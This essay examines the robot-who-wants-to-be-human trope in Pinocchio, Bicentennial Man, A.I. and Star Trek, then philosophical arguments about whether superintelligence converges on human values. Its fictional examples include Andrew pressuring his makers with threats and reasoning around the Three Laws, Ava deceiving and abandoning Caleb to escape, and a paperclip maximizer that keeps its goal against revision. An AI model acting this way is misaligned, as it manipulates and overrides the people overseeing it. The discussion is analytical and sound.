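# The wish to become human in stories about robots and AI

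## What the wish to become human is, and how it entered robot stories

In many stories about robots and artificial intelligence, the machine wants to become human. It may be stronger and cleverer than the people around it, but it still longs for a human body or human feelings, or for the law or other people to treat it as human. A famous short statement of this trope, or recurring plot device or character type, appears in the first episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which aired in September 1987.

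The character is Data, an android officer on a starship. As the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha describes the scene, the ship's new first officer, William Riker, finds him in a simulated forest, trying to whistle "Pop Goes the Weasel". Riker asks whether Data considers himself superior to humans. Data answers that he is, in many ways, and adds, "I would gladly give it up to be human." Riker replies, "Nice to meet you . . . Pinocchio."

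Grech (2012), in *The Pinocchio Syndrome and the Prosthetic Impulse in Science Fiction*, extends the nickname to the desire to become human, which he calls the "Pinocchio syndrome", and takes Data as his main case. He also quotes a tie-in novel by Jean Lorrah in which Data looks up Riker's reference and is stunned to find himself compared with the hero of "a story about the magical power of love". That description fits the Disney film fairly well, but it fits Collodi's book much less well.

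### Pinocchio in the book and in the film

Carlo Collodi began *The Adventures of Pinocchio* as a serial in an Italian children's magazine in 1881. His puppet behaves like a child even as an uncarved log, weeping and giggling in a carpenter's shop. Once he has hands and feet, he snatches his maker Geppetto's wig, kicks him and runs away. He tells the Talking Cricket that the only trade for him is eating, drinking, sleeping, playing and wandering about, and then kills the Cricket with a hammer. For two thirds of the book he does not wish to become a real boy, and he seems to think he is a boy already. In chapter 14 he grumbles that "we boys are really very unlucky", and in chapter 17 he explains that he refused his medicine because all boys hate medicine.

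Collodi first meant to end the story at what is now chapter 15, where two robbers hang the puppet from an oak tree. In that version, the puppet would never have wished to be human.

The wish comes in chapter 25 of 36, after Pinocchio has found the Fairy with Azure Hair again. She was a girl when he last saw her and is now a grown woman. He asks how she grew, because he would like to grow too. She tells him that marionettes never grow, and that they are born, live and die as marionettes. After hearing this, he says that he is tired of being one and that it is time for him to grow into a man "as everyone else does". The Fairy says that he will if he deserves it, and that good boys obey, study, work, tell the truth and go gladly to school. Pinocchio promises to do all of this, but he becomes unhappy when she says that school starts tomorrow.

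Pinocchio is not very preoccupied with his wish to become a real boy. Four chapters later, after he has behaved well for a year, the Fairy announces that his wish will come true the next day, and he has to ask her what it is. That evening, with the party already arranged, he leaves for the Land of Toys, a country without schools, where he turns into a donkey.

Pinocchio becomes a boy in the last chapter. By then he has spent months drawing water from a farmer's well to earn milk for his father and making baskets for money. He has saved fifty pennies for a new suit, but he gives them away when he hears that the Fairy is ill and penniless. She comes to him in a dream, praises his kind heart, and tells him that children who look after their parents deserve praise even if they are not models of obedience. He wakes up as a boy, with his old wooden body slumped against a chair. He earns the wish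 by good conduct, as the Fairy promised, but she rewards his care for others and more or less waives the obedience she had asked for.

Walt Disney found Collodi's rascal too unlikable, so in the 1940 film his studio made the puppet innocent as well as mischievous. The film also moves the wish to the beginning and gives it to Geppetto, who wishes on a star for his puppet to become a real boy. The Blue Fairy brings the puppet to life that night and immediately tells him how to become real. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, he becomes real after saving Geppetto. Unlike the book's hero, the film's hero therefore has one goal from his first scene to his last.

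Later robot stories often borrow from Disney's *Pinocchio*. David, the robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, searches for the Blue Fairy, and the murderous robot in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* sings "I've Got No Strings", a song from the Disney film. Some stories go back to the book. In *Short Circuit 2*, the robot Johnny Five sets out to study Collodi's novel alongside *Frankenstein*. But not every version of Pinocchio's story includes the wish to become human. In Aleksey Tolstoy's 1936 Russian retelling, the puppet neither reforms nor becomes human, and Tolstoy treats him as a good example.

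### The Tin Woodman and other ancestors

Grech names a second ancestor, the Tin Woodman in L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900). He starts out as a man, Nick Chopper. A witch enchants his axe, the axe cuts him to pieces, and tin parts replace what he loses. Without a heart he cannot love the woman he was going to marry, so he wants one. Grech reads this as an indirect wish to be human again. That is plausible, but the Woodman asks only for a heart, and he could have one and still be made of tin.

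Unlike Pinocchio, the Woodman wants to recover something he lost. Fairy tales have many characters like him, such as princes whom a curse has turned into beasts or birds and who want their old bodies back. Far fewer characters want a humanity they never had. Pinocchio does, and so does Hans Christian Andersen's little mermaid, who wishes to be human, and to gain an immortal soul, even before she falls in love with the prince. The typical robot of science fiction was never human either, which makes its wish harder to explain. The Woodman remembers loving someone, but a newly built robot has no such memory, so its author has to find another source for the wish.

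Artificial beings are much older than the wish to become human. Grech mentions two examples from Greek myth: the golden maidens whom the god Hephaestus made to help at his forge, and Talos, the bronze giant who threw rocks at ships approaching Crete. He describes their jobs but doesn't mention them wishing to be anything else.

### How common the trope is

Nobody seems to have properly measured how often stories depict the wish to become human. Grech writes that science fiction depicts it often, but his essay is a close reading of *Star Trek*, and he does not count stories. He also notes exceptions, such as Clifford Simak's "Desertion" (1944), in which a man and his dog take on alien bodies to live on Jupiter and like them so much that they refuse to change back.

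Theme Ontology, a project that labels stories by theme, lists fifteen stories under *the desire to be human*. It defines the theme broadly, as one in which a nonhuman character "longs to become more like a human being in some respect". The compilers rate the theme as major in eleven of the stories, minor in three, and central in one, the 1999 film *Bicentennial Man*, whose hero is the robot Andrew. At least eight of the fifteen concern robots or androids. Others do not, such as a television *Pinocchio* and a 1996 film of *The Island of Dr Moreau*, where the characters who long to be human are crosses between people and animals.

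Fifteen is a small number, and it depends on which stories the compilers have labelled. TV Tropes lists far more, from comics, folk tales, films and television, but its contributors add whatever examples occur to them. Neither catalogue counts the robot stories without the wish, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. TV Tropes does show that writers expect audiences to know the trope well enough to get a joke about it. In the comic *Scud the Disposable Assassin*, the robot hero hears about a script much like his own life, in which the hero's reward is to become human. He is disappointed, and asks the screenwriter to make the character proud of what he is.

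### Four wishes under one name

Data does not tell Riker what he means by being human. Grech divides the wish into a bodily part, the replacement of artificial limbs and organs with human ones, and a mental part, which includes conscious experience, real understanding and the drive to fulfil oneself. That division leaves little room for the things that only other people can give. It helps to separate four wishes:

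- A human body. Bubs, a robot in the film *Space Sweepers* (2021), saves money to buy human skin grafts. Pinocchio's wish is mostly of this kind, because he wants to grow and wood does not.
- Human feelings. The Tin Woodman wants a heart. Grid, a sentient computer virus in DC's comics, wants to feel any human emotion at all, and the one it gets is fear, when an enemy traps it inside its own robotic body.
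- Legal status. At the end of *Short Circuit 2* the United States government grants Johnny Five the rights of a citizen, and he takes the oath at a ceremony with other new Americans.
- Acceptance or love. Vision, the android in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, wants people to respect him as a person, and has no desire to become more human. Florentine, a robot in the television series *Real Humans*, wants a husband and a child, and lives in disguise as a woman to get them.

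A robot in a story can get any of these without the rest. Johnny Five becomes a citizen but still has a metal body, and Grid gets its emotion without anyone's affection. They also depend on different people. A parliament could give legal status to a machine that feels nothing, but it could not give the machine feelings.

The wish to be human differs from the wishes for freedom and revenge. A machine could become free by escaping its owners without changing what it is, and a machine that wants revenge wants to hurt people rather than join them.

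### What the wish is for

Suppose a woman wants a train ticket so that she can see her sister. The ticket is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps to get something else, while seeing her sister is a final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. We can tell them apart because the woman would stop caring about the ticket if her sister turned up at the front door.

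The same test works on fictional characters. The Tin Woodman wants a heart so that he can love, and if he could love without one he would have no reason to ask the Wizard for it. In the film *Upgrade*, an artificial intelligence called STEM wants a complete human body in order to "evolve", and chooses a particular man because he is healthy and has no implants. STEM's wish is instrumental too, and involves no admiration for humans. Data's remark to Riker sounds more like a final goal, since he names nothing that being human would get him and is willing to give up his other advantages for it.

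### From stories to real machines

Anthropomorphism means assuming without evidence that something non-human thinks, feels or wants as people do. A driver who says that her car hates cold mornings is doing this harmlessly, but she would be making a mistake if she acted as though the car had feelings. A vet who concludes that a dog is in pain after watching it limp and flinch is not anthropomorphising, because the vet has evidence.

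Inside a story the problem hardly arises, because the author decides what is true there. Collodi writes that the log weeps like a child, and so it does. Data wants to be human because his writers gave him the line. The trouble starts when someone takes the wish out of the story and expects it of a machine that engineers might build. Such a person could be making any of three claims:

1. A machine would want to be human.
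2. A machine would want what humans want, such as company, status or a long life.
3. A machine would care about humans, in the sense of minding what happens to them.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, but they are easy to confuse because a robot who longs to be like people in these stories is usually also fond of them. Vision wants the respect that most people want but does not want to be human. Florentine wants to be human and wants a family, as many humans do, but in the second season of *Real Humans* she harms a baby's parents by taking the baby from a hotel room to get one. We can also imagine a machine that looks after a patient devotedly while wanting neither a human body nor anything else for itself.

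Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other two. An engineer who showed that a machine wanted company would still have to find out whether it minded hurting people. If the orthogonality thesis is right, and almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, then a machine's intelligence alone does not establish any of the three.

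## Why Andrew, David and Data want to be human

Andrew, David and Data are the best-known robots who want to be human, and their stories give different reasons for the wish. We can compare where each robot's wish comes from, what would satisfy it, who decides whether he counts as human, what he gives up to become human, and how his story ends.

### Andrew

In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, a long story from 1976, a household robot spends two hundred years becoming a man. Like Isaac Asimov's other robots, he has to follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which are roughly these:

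1. A robot may not hurt a human being, or do nothing while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human beings, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

Liptak's *The Semisesquicentennial Man* traces the Laws to a conversation in which Asimov's editor, John W. Campbell, told him that his robots would have to follow three rules. The order of the Laws matters a great deal to Andrew. Obedience outranks self-preservation, so a robot has to take itself apart if anyone orders it to.

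At first, Andrew doesn't want to be human, or want much of anything. U.S. Robots, the company that built him, sold him as a servant to Gerald Martin, a regional politician. When Martin's younger daughter, whom Andrew calls Little Miss, orders him to carve her a pendant from a scrap of wood, he shows artistic talent. The company's robopsychologist attributes this to luck, since his colleagues can only approximate the mathematics of a robot's brain. Gunn (2023), in *The Bicentennial Man by Isaac Asimov*, also treats it as an accident. Andrew tells Martin that he enjoys carving. He explains that it makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, and that this seems to be what Martin means by "enjoy."

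Martin sells the carvings and puts half the money into an account in Andrew's name. Some thirty years later, Andrew offers Martin everything in the account, nearly six hundred thousand dollars, for his freedom. Martin is hurt, and the case goes to court, where the opposing lawyer keeps repeating that only a human being can be free. Andrew replies that only someone who wishes for freedom can be free, and that he wishes for it. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object with a mind that can understand freedom and want it. So far the lawyer has connected being free with being human, while Andrew has said nothing about wanting to be human.

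Once Andrew is free, he slowly starts to change. After Martin dies, Andrew puts on an old pair of trousers, a present from Little Miss's son George. George points out that a robot needs neither warmth nor modesty. Andrew says that he feels bare without clothes, and that other robots go without them because they are not free. Later he sets off alone for the library to find out about human beings, and two young men stop him on the way. They order him to undress and stand on his head, and they are discussing whether to make him dismantle himself when George arrives. Andrew could not have refused under the Second Law or fought back under the First. The Martins then campaign for a law against orders that harm robots. The World Legislature passes one, with weak penalties, on the day Little Miss dies.

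Next Andrew changes his body. U.S. Robots can build androids that look human down to the texture of the skin, but it has never sold one, because its market research suggested that people would find them too human. George's son Paul, a lawyer, argues to the company's president that Andrew's positronic brain (Asimov's invented term for a robot's brain) is Andrew, that the rest of him is the brain's property, and that the company must replace that property or face a lawsuit. Andrew takes a full minute to approve the threat, because it means bullying a human being.

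After getting an android body, Andrew takes up science and designs a chamber that lets him get energy from food instead of an atomic cell. U.S. Robots installs it after he threatens to go into business with the technology himself. Magdescu, the company's research director, thinks Andrew is already better than a man and calls becoming one "a puny ambition".

Andrew only hints at his wish to become human until the age of 173, when he states it outright after five years on the Moon. There he was in charge of twenty human scientists, and the robots deferred to him as they would to a man. He asks his lawyer why he is not a human being. The lawyer tells him that he is one in practice, but Andrew wants to be one in law.

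That decision belongs to the World Legislature. Chee Li-hsing, who chairs its science committee, sympathises with him and compares him to the groups of people who have had to fight for their rights. But she tells him that the legislators, who could declare a stone statue to be a man, are about as likely to do that as to declare him one. She also warns that if he makes too much trouble, they may find it simpler to have him dismantled.

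Andrew's lawyers bring a case arguing that a debt to a man with an artificial heart need not be repaid, because with a robotic organ he is no longer human. They intend to lose, and to get as broad a ruling as possible. After years of appeals, the World Court decides that no number of artificial parts can stop a human body from being human. This leaves the brain as the only test, and Andrew's is made of platinum and iridium instead of living cells.

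Andrew comes to think that nobody really cares what a brain is made of. He thinks people can tolerate an immortal robot but not an immortal human being, because they can bear their own deaths only as long as everyone dies. He therefore has a surgeon alter the connection between his brain and his organic nerves so that the electrical potential slowly drains from his brain, leaving him about a year to live. The surgeon is a robot, and the First Law forbids it to harm a human being, so Andrew reminds it that he is a robot too. But he looks so much like a man that the surgeon obeys his order as if he were one.

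### The Third Law argument

Li-hsing protests that Andrew must be violating the Third Law by arranging his own death. Andrew disagrees, because he had to choose between the death of his body and "the death of my aspirations and desires". He considers the loss of his aspirations the greater death, so he thinks he would have broken the Third Law by giving them up to keep his body alive.

The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence. Andrew takes his existence to include his hopes as well as the working of his body. He reasons that he would lose more of himself by giving up on becoming human than by letting his body stop, so the Third Law requires him to have the operation.

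It's a clever argument, but it has two weaknesses. One is that Paul won Andrew his android body by arguing that the brain is Andrew and everything else is property, but the operation drains the brain. If Paul was right, Andrew has given up himself rather than his body.

The argument is also weak because the vote may go against him. Andrew says the operation will have been worth it even then, because it will end his striving. But he would then have lost both his body and his aspirations, and the Third Law required him to keep at least one. At best, the argument justifies taking a chance, and Andrew himself calls what he did a "gamble".

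Andrew has also had about a century of practice at reasoning his way around the Laws. He needs a full minute before he can let Paul bully the president of U.S. Robots, but when he threatens Magdescu years later he hardly hesitates, because he is learning to reason that apparent cruelty may be kindness in the long run. By the time he returns from the Moon, he is giving orders to human beings without noticing. Unsurprisingly, he finds a reading of the Third Law that lets him do what he wants.

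By accepting death, Andrew wins over people whom nothing else had moved, and on the two hundredth anniversary of his construction the World President declares him a man. On his deathbed he tries to make this his last thought, but his last thought is of Little Miss.

Asimov and Robert Silverberg turned the story into a novel, *The Positronic Man* (1992). According to Publishers Weekly's review, it follows the original step by step, keeping whole paragraphs, and adds scenes for length. The 1999 film, with Robin Williams as Andrew, departs further from the story. A 2014 blog post, *The Bicentennial Man by Isaac Asimov*, notes that the film adds a romance and calls the romance "charming and moving", if not entirely convincing.

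In the film, Andrew falls in love with Portia, Little Miss's granddaughter, and asks the World Congress to declare him human so that they can marry. The Congress refuses because he is immortal, and he arranges to grow old with her. He dies during the broadcast in which the Congress finally recognises him as human and validates the marriage. The filmmakers give Andrew a practical reason to want the legal status. Asimov's Andrew has nobody to marry, and all the human Martins are dead by the time he petitions the Legislature.

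### David

David started out as a robot who didn't know he was one. He first appears in Brian Aldiss's very short story *Supertoys Last All Summer Long*, which Aldiss's website dates to 1967 and most other accounts to 1969. Monica Swinton and her husband Henry live in an overcrowded city where couples need official permission to have a child, and they have David while they wait for it. Monica has tried to love him. David keeps starting letters to tell her he loves her but never finishes one. He asks his robot teddy bear how you can tell real things from things that aren't real, and the bear, which specialises in comfort, assures him they are both real. When the Swintons win permission to conceive, they start wondering whether David will have to go back to the factory.

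David never wishes to be human in this story. In the recorded interview *A story lives forever*, Aldiss explained that David's makers programmed him to think of himself as a small boy, and that he believes it. David hates his psychiatrist for making him feel that he isn't real, and he ends up wondering whether his parents are real, but it doesn't occur to him that he might become something else.

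David's wish to become human originated with the film adaptation. Stanley Kubrick bought the rights to the original story in 1982 and developed the project with several writers. He wanted a robot version of *Pinocchio*, and he gave Collodi's book to the novelist Ian Watson, who wrote the screen story. Kubrick died in 1999 before making the film. Steven Spielberg wrote the final script and directed it as *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001).

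In the film, a company called Cybertronics sets out to build a robot child who will love its parents. Henry and Monica Swinton have a son, Martin, but doctors are keeping him frozen because he has an incurable illness. Henry brings David home on trial. David is polite and slightly eerie until Monica decides to keep him and reads him a fixed sequence of words, which switches on his love for her. Nobody can reverse this, so if the Swintons ever change their minds, Cybertronics will have to destroy him.

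Then Martin recovers and comes home. The boys become rivals, and Martin gets Monica to read *Pinocchio* aloud to them both. At a party some other children frighten David. He clings to Martin, and they fall into the swimming pool, where Martin nearly drowns. Monica sets out to return David to the company, can't go through with it, and leaves him in a forest instead. He begs her not to and asks whether he could come home if he became a real boy, as Pinocchio did. She tells him it is only a story, but he goes to look for the Blue Fairy.

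The film therefore shows how the wish forms. David is built to love Monica, but he gets the idea of becoming a real boy from a bedtime story and seizes on it when he needs a way back to her. Cybertronics didn't plan this, and when David reaches the laboratory, his designer, Professor Hobby, is delighted, because no robot before him had wanted anything that people hadn't told it to want.

David wants Monica to love him, and he thinks she would if he were a real boy, so he looks for the Blue Fairy, who he believes can make him one. His reasoning makes some sense, since Monica has just kept her real son, Martin, and abandoned David, though she may also have acted out of fear for Martin. Gigolo Joe, a robot prostitute who travels with David, is bleaker about her. He tells David that Monica loves what he does for her, as Joe's customers love what Joe does for them, and that this is different from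 loving him.

A human child would eventually have given up the wish or outgrown it. David can't, because his love can't fade and he never ages. He finds a statue of the Blue Fairy in a submerged amusement park off New York. He sits in front of it in a small submersible, asking her to make him a real boy, until his power fails and the sea freezes over him.

Two thousand years later, after humans have died out, more advanced robots dig David out of the ice. They can't make him a boy, but they can bring Monica back for a single day, using a lock of her hair that his teddy bear has kept. David accepts. She spends the day with him and tells him she loves him, and he falls asleep beside her, which he has never been able to do before. Although he never becomes human, he doesn't seem to mind.

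### Data

Data's writers explained his wish less in seven seasons of television and four films than Spielberg explained David's in one film. According to Quote-Unquote Apps' *Do we want to be more human*, the original description of the character had Data try to become human without ever fully managing it, which would let him observe people from a slight distance, as Spock had done in the first *Star Trek* series.

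Data tells Riker that he would gladly give up his advantages to be human, but he refuses the chance in "Hide and Q", which aired eight weeks later. In that episode, an immensely powerful being named Q lends his powers to Riker, who uses them to give his friends presents and offers to make Data human. In the fan transcripts in ChrisLundquist's *tng json*, Data agrees that he has always wanted this, but says, "I never wanted to compound one illusion with another." He explains that the change might be real to Q, and perhaps to Riker, but not to him.

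The natural reading of Data's refusal is that he wants to become human by his own efforts and that a humanity someone else gave him wouldn't count, but one scene in which everybody refuses is limited evidence for this. According to *Hide and Q* (2011), a recap on Tor.com, the blind officer La Forge turns down working eyes, remarking that he doesn't like who he would have to thank, and the others also return their gifts. The gifts had to fail because the writers wanted to show that Riker couldn't handle the power, and they needed Data to still be an android in the next episode.

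The series gives only a few hints about where Data's wish to be human comes from. In the first episode he doesn't know the word "snoop", and he suggests that snooping may be a kind of human behaviour he was "not designed to emulate". This implies that his maker, Noonien Soong, designed him to emulate other kinds. Soong also gave him the knowledge and memories of a few hundred human colonists. An essay in the online magazine Reactor offers a simpler explanation. Soong set out to build an android who could pass as human, and Data, who is childlike in many ways, accepts his father's wishes without question. The essay adds that most of Data's friends never try to talk him out of wanting to be human.

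Lore is a problem for all of these explanations. In "Datalore" (1988) the crew find this second android, whom Soong built before Data, in the same form and with similar human memories. Lore says that Soong made him so completely human that the colonists became envious and asked for a less perfect android, which was Data. Data admits to him, "I keep trying to be more human, and keep failing." Lore jokes, sings and uses contractions with an ease that Data lacks.

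Lore also despises people. He tells Data that the two of them are completely different from humans, and he calls Starfleet's long training a way to make up for limited human ability. After drugging Data and taking his place, he asks the unconscious Data whether he really wants to be as stupid as humans, and kicks him in the head. Then he tries to feed the crew to a giant crystalline creature that lives on other beings' life force. Lore boasts that Soong gave him the full richness of human needs and ambitions, and he does have many human wants, but he has no concern for humans.

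Lore has the same maker, design and kind of memories as Data but doesn't wish to be human, so none of these can be enough to produce the wish. The obvious difference between the brothers is that Lore has emotions. Perhaps Data wants to be human because he knows he lacks them, much as the Tin Woodman knows he has no heart. This is the best guess the series allows, but it's not clear why someone without emotions would mind not having them, and the writers never settled how Data could give anything up "gladly".

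"The Measure of a Man" (1989) separates Data's wish to be human from his legal status. A scientist named Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart to find out how to copy him, and Data refuses. "All this passion over a machine?" asks Phillipa Louvois, the legal officer hearing the case (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*). She first rules that Data is Starfleet's property, as DeCandido (2011) recounts in his *Star Trek* rewatch. Captain Picard challenges the ruling, and because Louvois has no staff, Riker has to argue against his friend Data. Riker gets Data to bend steel with his bare hands, removes his forearm, and switches him off.

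Picard responds by asking Data about the things he packed when he expected to leave the ship, which show sentiment and memory. He then cross-examines Maddox about what makes someone sentient. According to *The Measure of a Man* (2015), an anniversary article on the official *Star Trek* site, Picard argues that Data is a sentient being with the rights that go with it. Louvois decides that Data is not property and may choose for himself, though she doesn't claim to know whether he has a soul.

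Andrew thinks he has to legally become a man before he will be safe from dismantling. Data gets that safety as an android. Picard never argues that he is human, and Data doesn't ask anyone to declare him so. Data still wants to be human afterwards, so he can't have wanted it for legal protection.

Data comes closest to justifying the wish in "The Offspring" (1990), in which he builds a daughter, Lal. Shapiro's *The Offspring* describes how he transfers programs from his own brain to hers by a method that people had thought impossible. While working in the ship's bar, Lal watches human beings and realises that she is different from them. According to Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch (2012), she asks her father why he keeps trying to be more human when he can't be. He replies that he has struggled with this question himself, and that the struggle is the most important part. He says they should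 try to be more than they are, and that the effort is rewarding even if they never reach the goal. Data presents this as his own philosophy, but it is also very close to what the show's creators had planned for the character before he spoke his first line.

Lal comes closer to being human than Data does. In lines from the episode collected by TrekCore, Data says he can give her attention but is "incapable of giving her love". Lal begins to feel fear, and later tells him that she loves him. Her feelings are a symptom of a fault in her brain that kills her.

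Soong makes Data a chip that will give him emotions, but Lore steals it in "Brothers" (1990). In the two-part "Descent" (1993) Lore uses it to feed Data feelings of his choosing, and, as IMDb's *Descent, Part II* notes, he switches off Data's ethical program to win him over. Data gets the chip back, and in the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994) he installs it. He laughs at a joke that La Forge told him seven years earlier. Then fear paralyses him while an enemy carries La Forge off, and he asks Picard to deactivate him. Picard refuses and tells him to learn to live with his feelings, as people do.

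Two years later, in *Star Trek: First Contact*, Data turns down another offer. The Borg Queen, who rules a race of part-machine conquerors, grafts human skin on to his arm and face and wants his help in return. He pretends to accept, then betrays her. Afterwards he tells Picard that she tempted him for 0.68 seconds.

Data dies saving Picard in *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002). In the first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), Picard meets him again inside a computer simulation, where Maddox has preserved his mind. Data asks Picard to switch it off. He wants to live, however briefly, knowing that his life is finite, since he thinks love and friendship are precious to people partly because they don't last. Picard does so, and Data grows old and dies. The writers brought him back in 2023 in an older-looking artificial body.

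### Which of them wants it for its own sake?

David is more or less in the position of the woman in the earlier example, who would lose interest in her train ticket if her sister turned up at the door. He wants to be a real boy so that Monica will love him and let him come home. When the robots offer him Monica without making him real, he accepts, and his wish to be real plays no further part in the story. The wish is instrumental. But someone who found him under the ice and heard only his request to the statue would think that being real was the one thing he wanted for its own sake, because he has pursued it longer than Andrew or Data and has asked for nothing else.

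Andrew's motive is harder to identify. He seems to want freedom first, then to be human as a result, and finally to be human for its own sake. The order of events supports this reading, and his exchange with Li-hsing supports it more strongly. She asks what right he could want that he doesn't have. He starts with the right to life, since any human being in authority could order his dismantling, but then breaks off and admits that he wants to be a man. He can't have wanted this mainly in order to stay alive, because he gives up his life for it.

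Some passages fit this explanation less well. Andrew tells Li-hsing that he has wanted to be human "through six generations of human beings", which must be nearly his whole existence. If that is true, the wish is older than his request for freedom, and Asimov kept it from his readers. The one early hint is that Andrew has forgotten his serial number because he didn't want to remember it. But he may equally be reading the wish back into his past, as people do with something that has come to matter a great deal to them.

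Andrew probably wants to be human for its own sake, but his attachment to the Martins matters too. After Paul dies, Andrew feels more exposed to a hostile world, and Asimov says that this makes him more determined to go on. Paul had called himself "the last of the human Martins", as though Andrew were a Martin of another kind. This and Andrew's last thought could mean that he wanted to be human in order to belong to the family. But he keeps going for decades after Paul's death, when no vote could make him one of the family. In the film, he wants to be human at least partly so that he can marry Portia.

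Data seems to want to be human for its own sake, because he never says what it would get him. But if that were his only reason, he should have accepted Riker's offer. His answer to Lal suggests that he most values the effort to improve himself. In that case being human is a means for him as well, because it gives him something to work towards. His request in the simulation suggests instead that he wanted it for its own sake, since he could have gone on there indefinitely and preferred a finite life like a person's. The two scenes were written thirty years apart by different writers and may not be consistent.

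Andrew and Data both choose to die, but for different reasons. Andrew accepts death so that the Legislature will make him a man, and he would have had no reason to visit the surgeon if it had done so anyway. Data wants a life that ends because he thinks this is part of what gives human lives their meaning.

Each of these stories also has a machine that does not want to be human. Before the operation, Andrew asks the robot surgeon whether it would be better to be a man. The surgeon replies that it would be better to be a better surgeon, and that he would need to be a more advanced robot to become one. Gigolo Joe helps David look for the Blue Fairy and asks nothing from her for himself. Lore thinks Data's ambition is stupid.

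These comparisons are imperfect. Asimov says the surgeon has a limited mind, so he may not be clever enough to want what Andrew wants, and Lore believes he is human enough already. Still, Lore is at least as intelligent as Data, and intelligence hasn't made him want to join the people around him.

U.S. Robots treats Andrew's wish as a defect in one design. After he gets his android body, the company starts using a single giant brain to control up to a thousand robots. Paul suspects that this is a reaction to Andrew. He explains that the brain will have no body it could want to change, and that the robots it controls won't want anything because they have no brains of their own.

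## The view that artificial minds would come to want what people want

Many people who don't expect robots to long for a human body still expect a clever enough machine to turn out rather like a good person. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper that argues against this expectation, gives the popular version as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". The convergence claim goes further, holding that sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same goals as people, however those minds came about.

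The main arguments for convergence are that a machine would behave morally, take on the ends of the people who raised it, or serve the people who built it, but not that it would want to be human, as machines in the stories do. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) criticize AI researchers for often confusing human intelligence with human psychology, and they point out that nobody knows how human-like a generally intelligent machine's psychology would have to be. The wish to be human would be part of that psychology, so even a machine that matched people at every kind of problem might not have it.

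### Wishing to be human, wanting what humans want, and caring about humans

Someone could accept any of the arguments for convergence and still know little about what a machine would want for itself.

A swindler who empties pensioners' bank accounts may want money, company, admiration and a long life, as most people do, and still care only about himself.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot protects a boy from another robot sent to kill him. At the end it insists that the boy and his mother lower it into molten steel, because the chip in its head could help someone build machines that would later destroy most of humanity. It protects people about as well as anyone could, but it wants nothing for itself, including to become human or to stay alive.

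Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to live among people. She tells Caleb, the young man who has come to test her, that she would like to visit a busy street corner and watch the people there. When she escapes, she covers her body with artificial skin so that she can pass as a woman. She leaves Caleb locked in the building, where he will probably die, and takes the helicopter that was there to fetch him.

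An artificial mind can want to become human, a wish hardly any people have had, without wanting what people usually want. STEM, in *Upgrade*, wants a human body but shows no interest in friends or family.

### The argument from reason

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out a version of this argument that he credits to the mathematician Olle Häggström. It goes roughly like this:

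1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers call this moral realism.
2. We can know these truths, so a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human being, would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it. This is moral internalism.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be moved to do what it ought to do.

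Dung thinks the assumptions are reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% leaned the other way. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

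He doesn't think the argument works even if all its assumptions are true. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in practical matters, and a machine might be neither. The stronger kind of internalist has a different problem. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give her friends sound advice about right and wrong, but feel no inclination to follow it herself. Strong internalists accept that she could exist but deny that she is sincerely judging anything to be right or wrong, because on their view someone who isn't moved is only using the words.

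If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everybody, a strong internalist would likewise conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung remarks, and he seems right. Strong internalism is a view about which states of mind count as moral judgements, so we can't use it to predict which states of mind a machine will have.

A defender of the argument therefore needs some other reason to think that intelligence and moral motivation go together. Dung discusses two attempts to give one. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and it would notice that making paperclips isn't worth spending eternity on. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites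 the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, nobody could easily remove a machine's moral sense without damaging the rest of its mind.

Dung answers both by separating ability from motive. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the orthogonality thesis, had already accepted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. But Dung says that if the machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its excellent moral opinions, and it has a good reason not to revise its goal, since doing so would probably mean fewer paperclips.

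This is a better answer to Müller and Cannon than to Railton. Railton's argument requires the machine to have picked up some moral responsiveness while it was learning everything else, before it had a fixed goal to defend. It doesn't require the machine to reason its way from paperclips to kindness. Dung leaves some room for this, because he thinks it is an open question whether a machine could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks while pursuing just any goal.

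### Petersen's machine that has to work out its own goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) tries to show that a superintelligent machine would be moral without relying on internalism, starting mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts.

He takes Bostrom's own example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it would snap in use, or if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

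It is hard to explain how a machine could learn a new final goal. We can learn instrumental goals by checking whether they help with some further goal. But if a machine corrects its final goal against a further standard, that standard was its final goal all along, and if it changes the goal without one, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't change what we want. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. A goal that both demands and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres needs fixing, and a machine can recognise this without a further goal. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to prefer good cheer to money.

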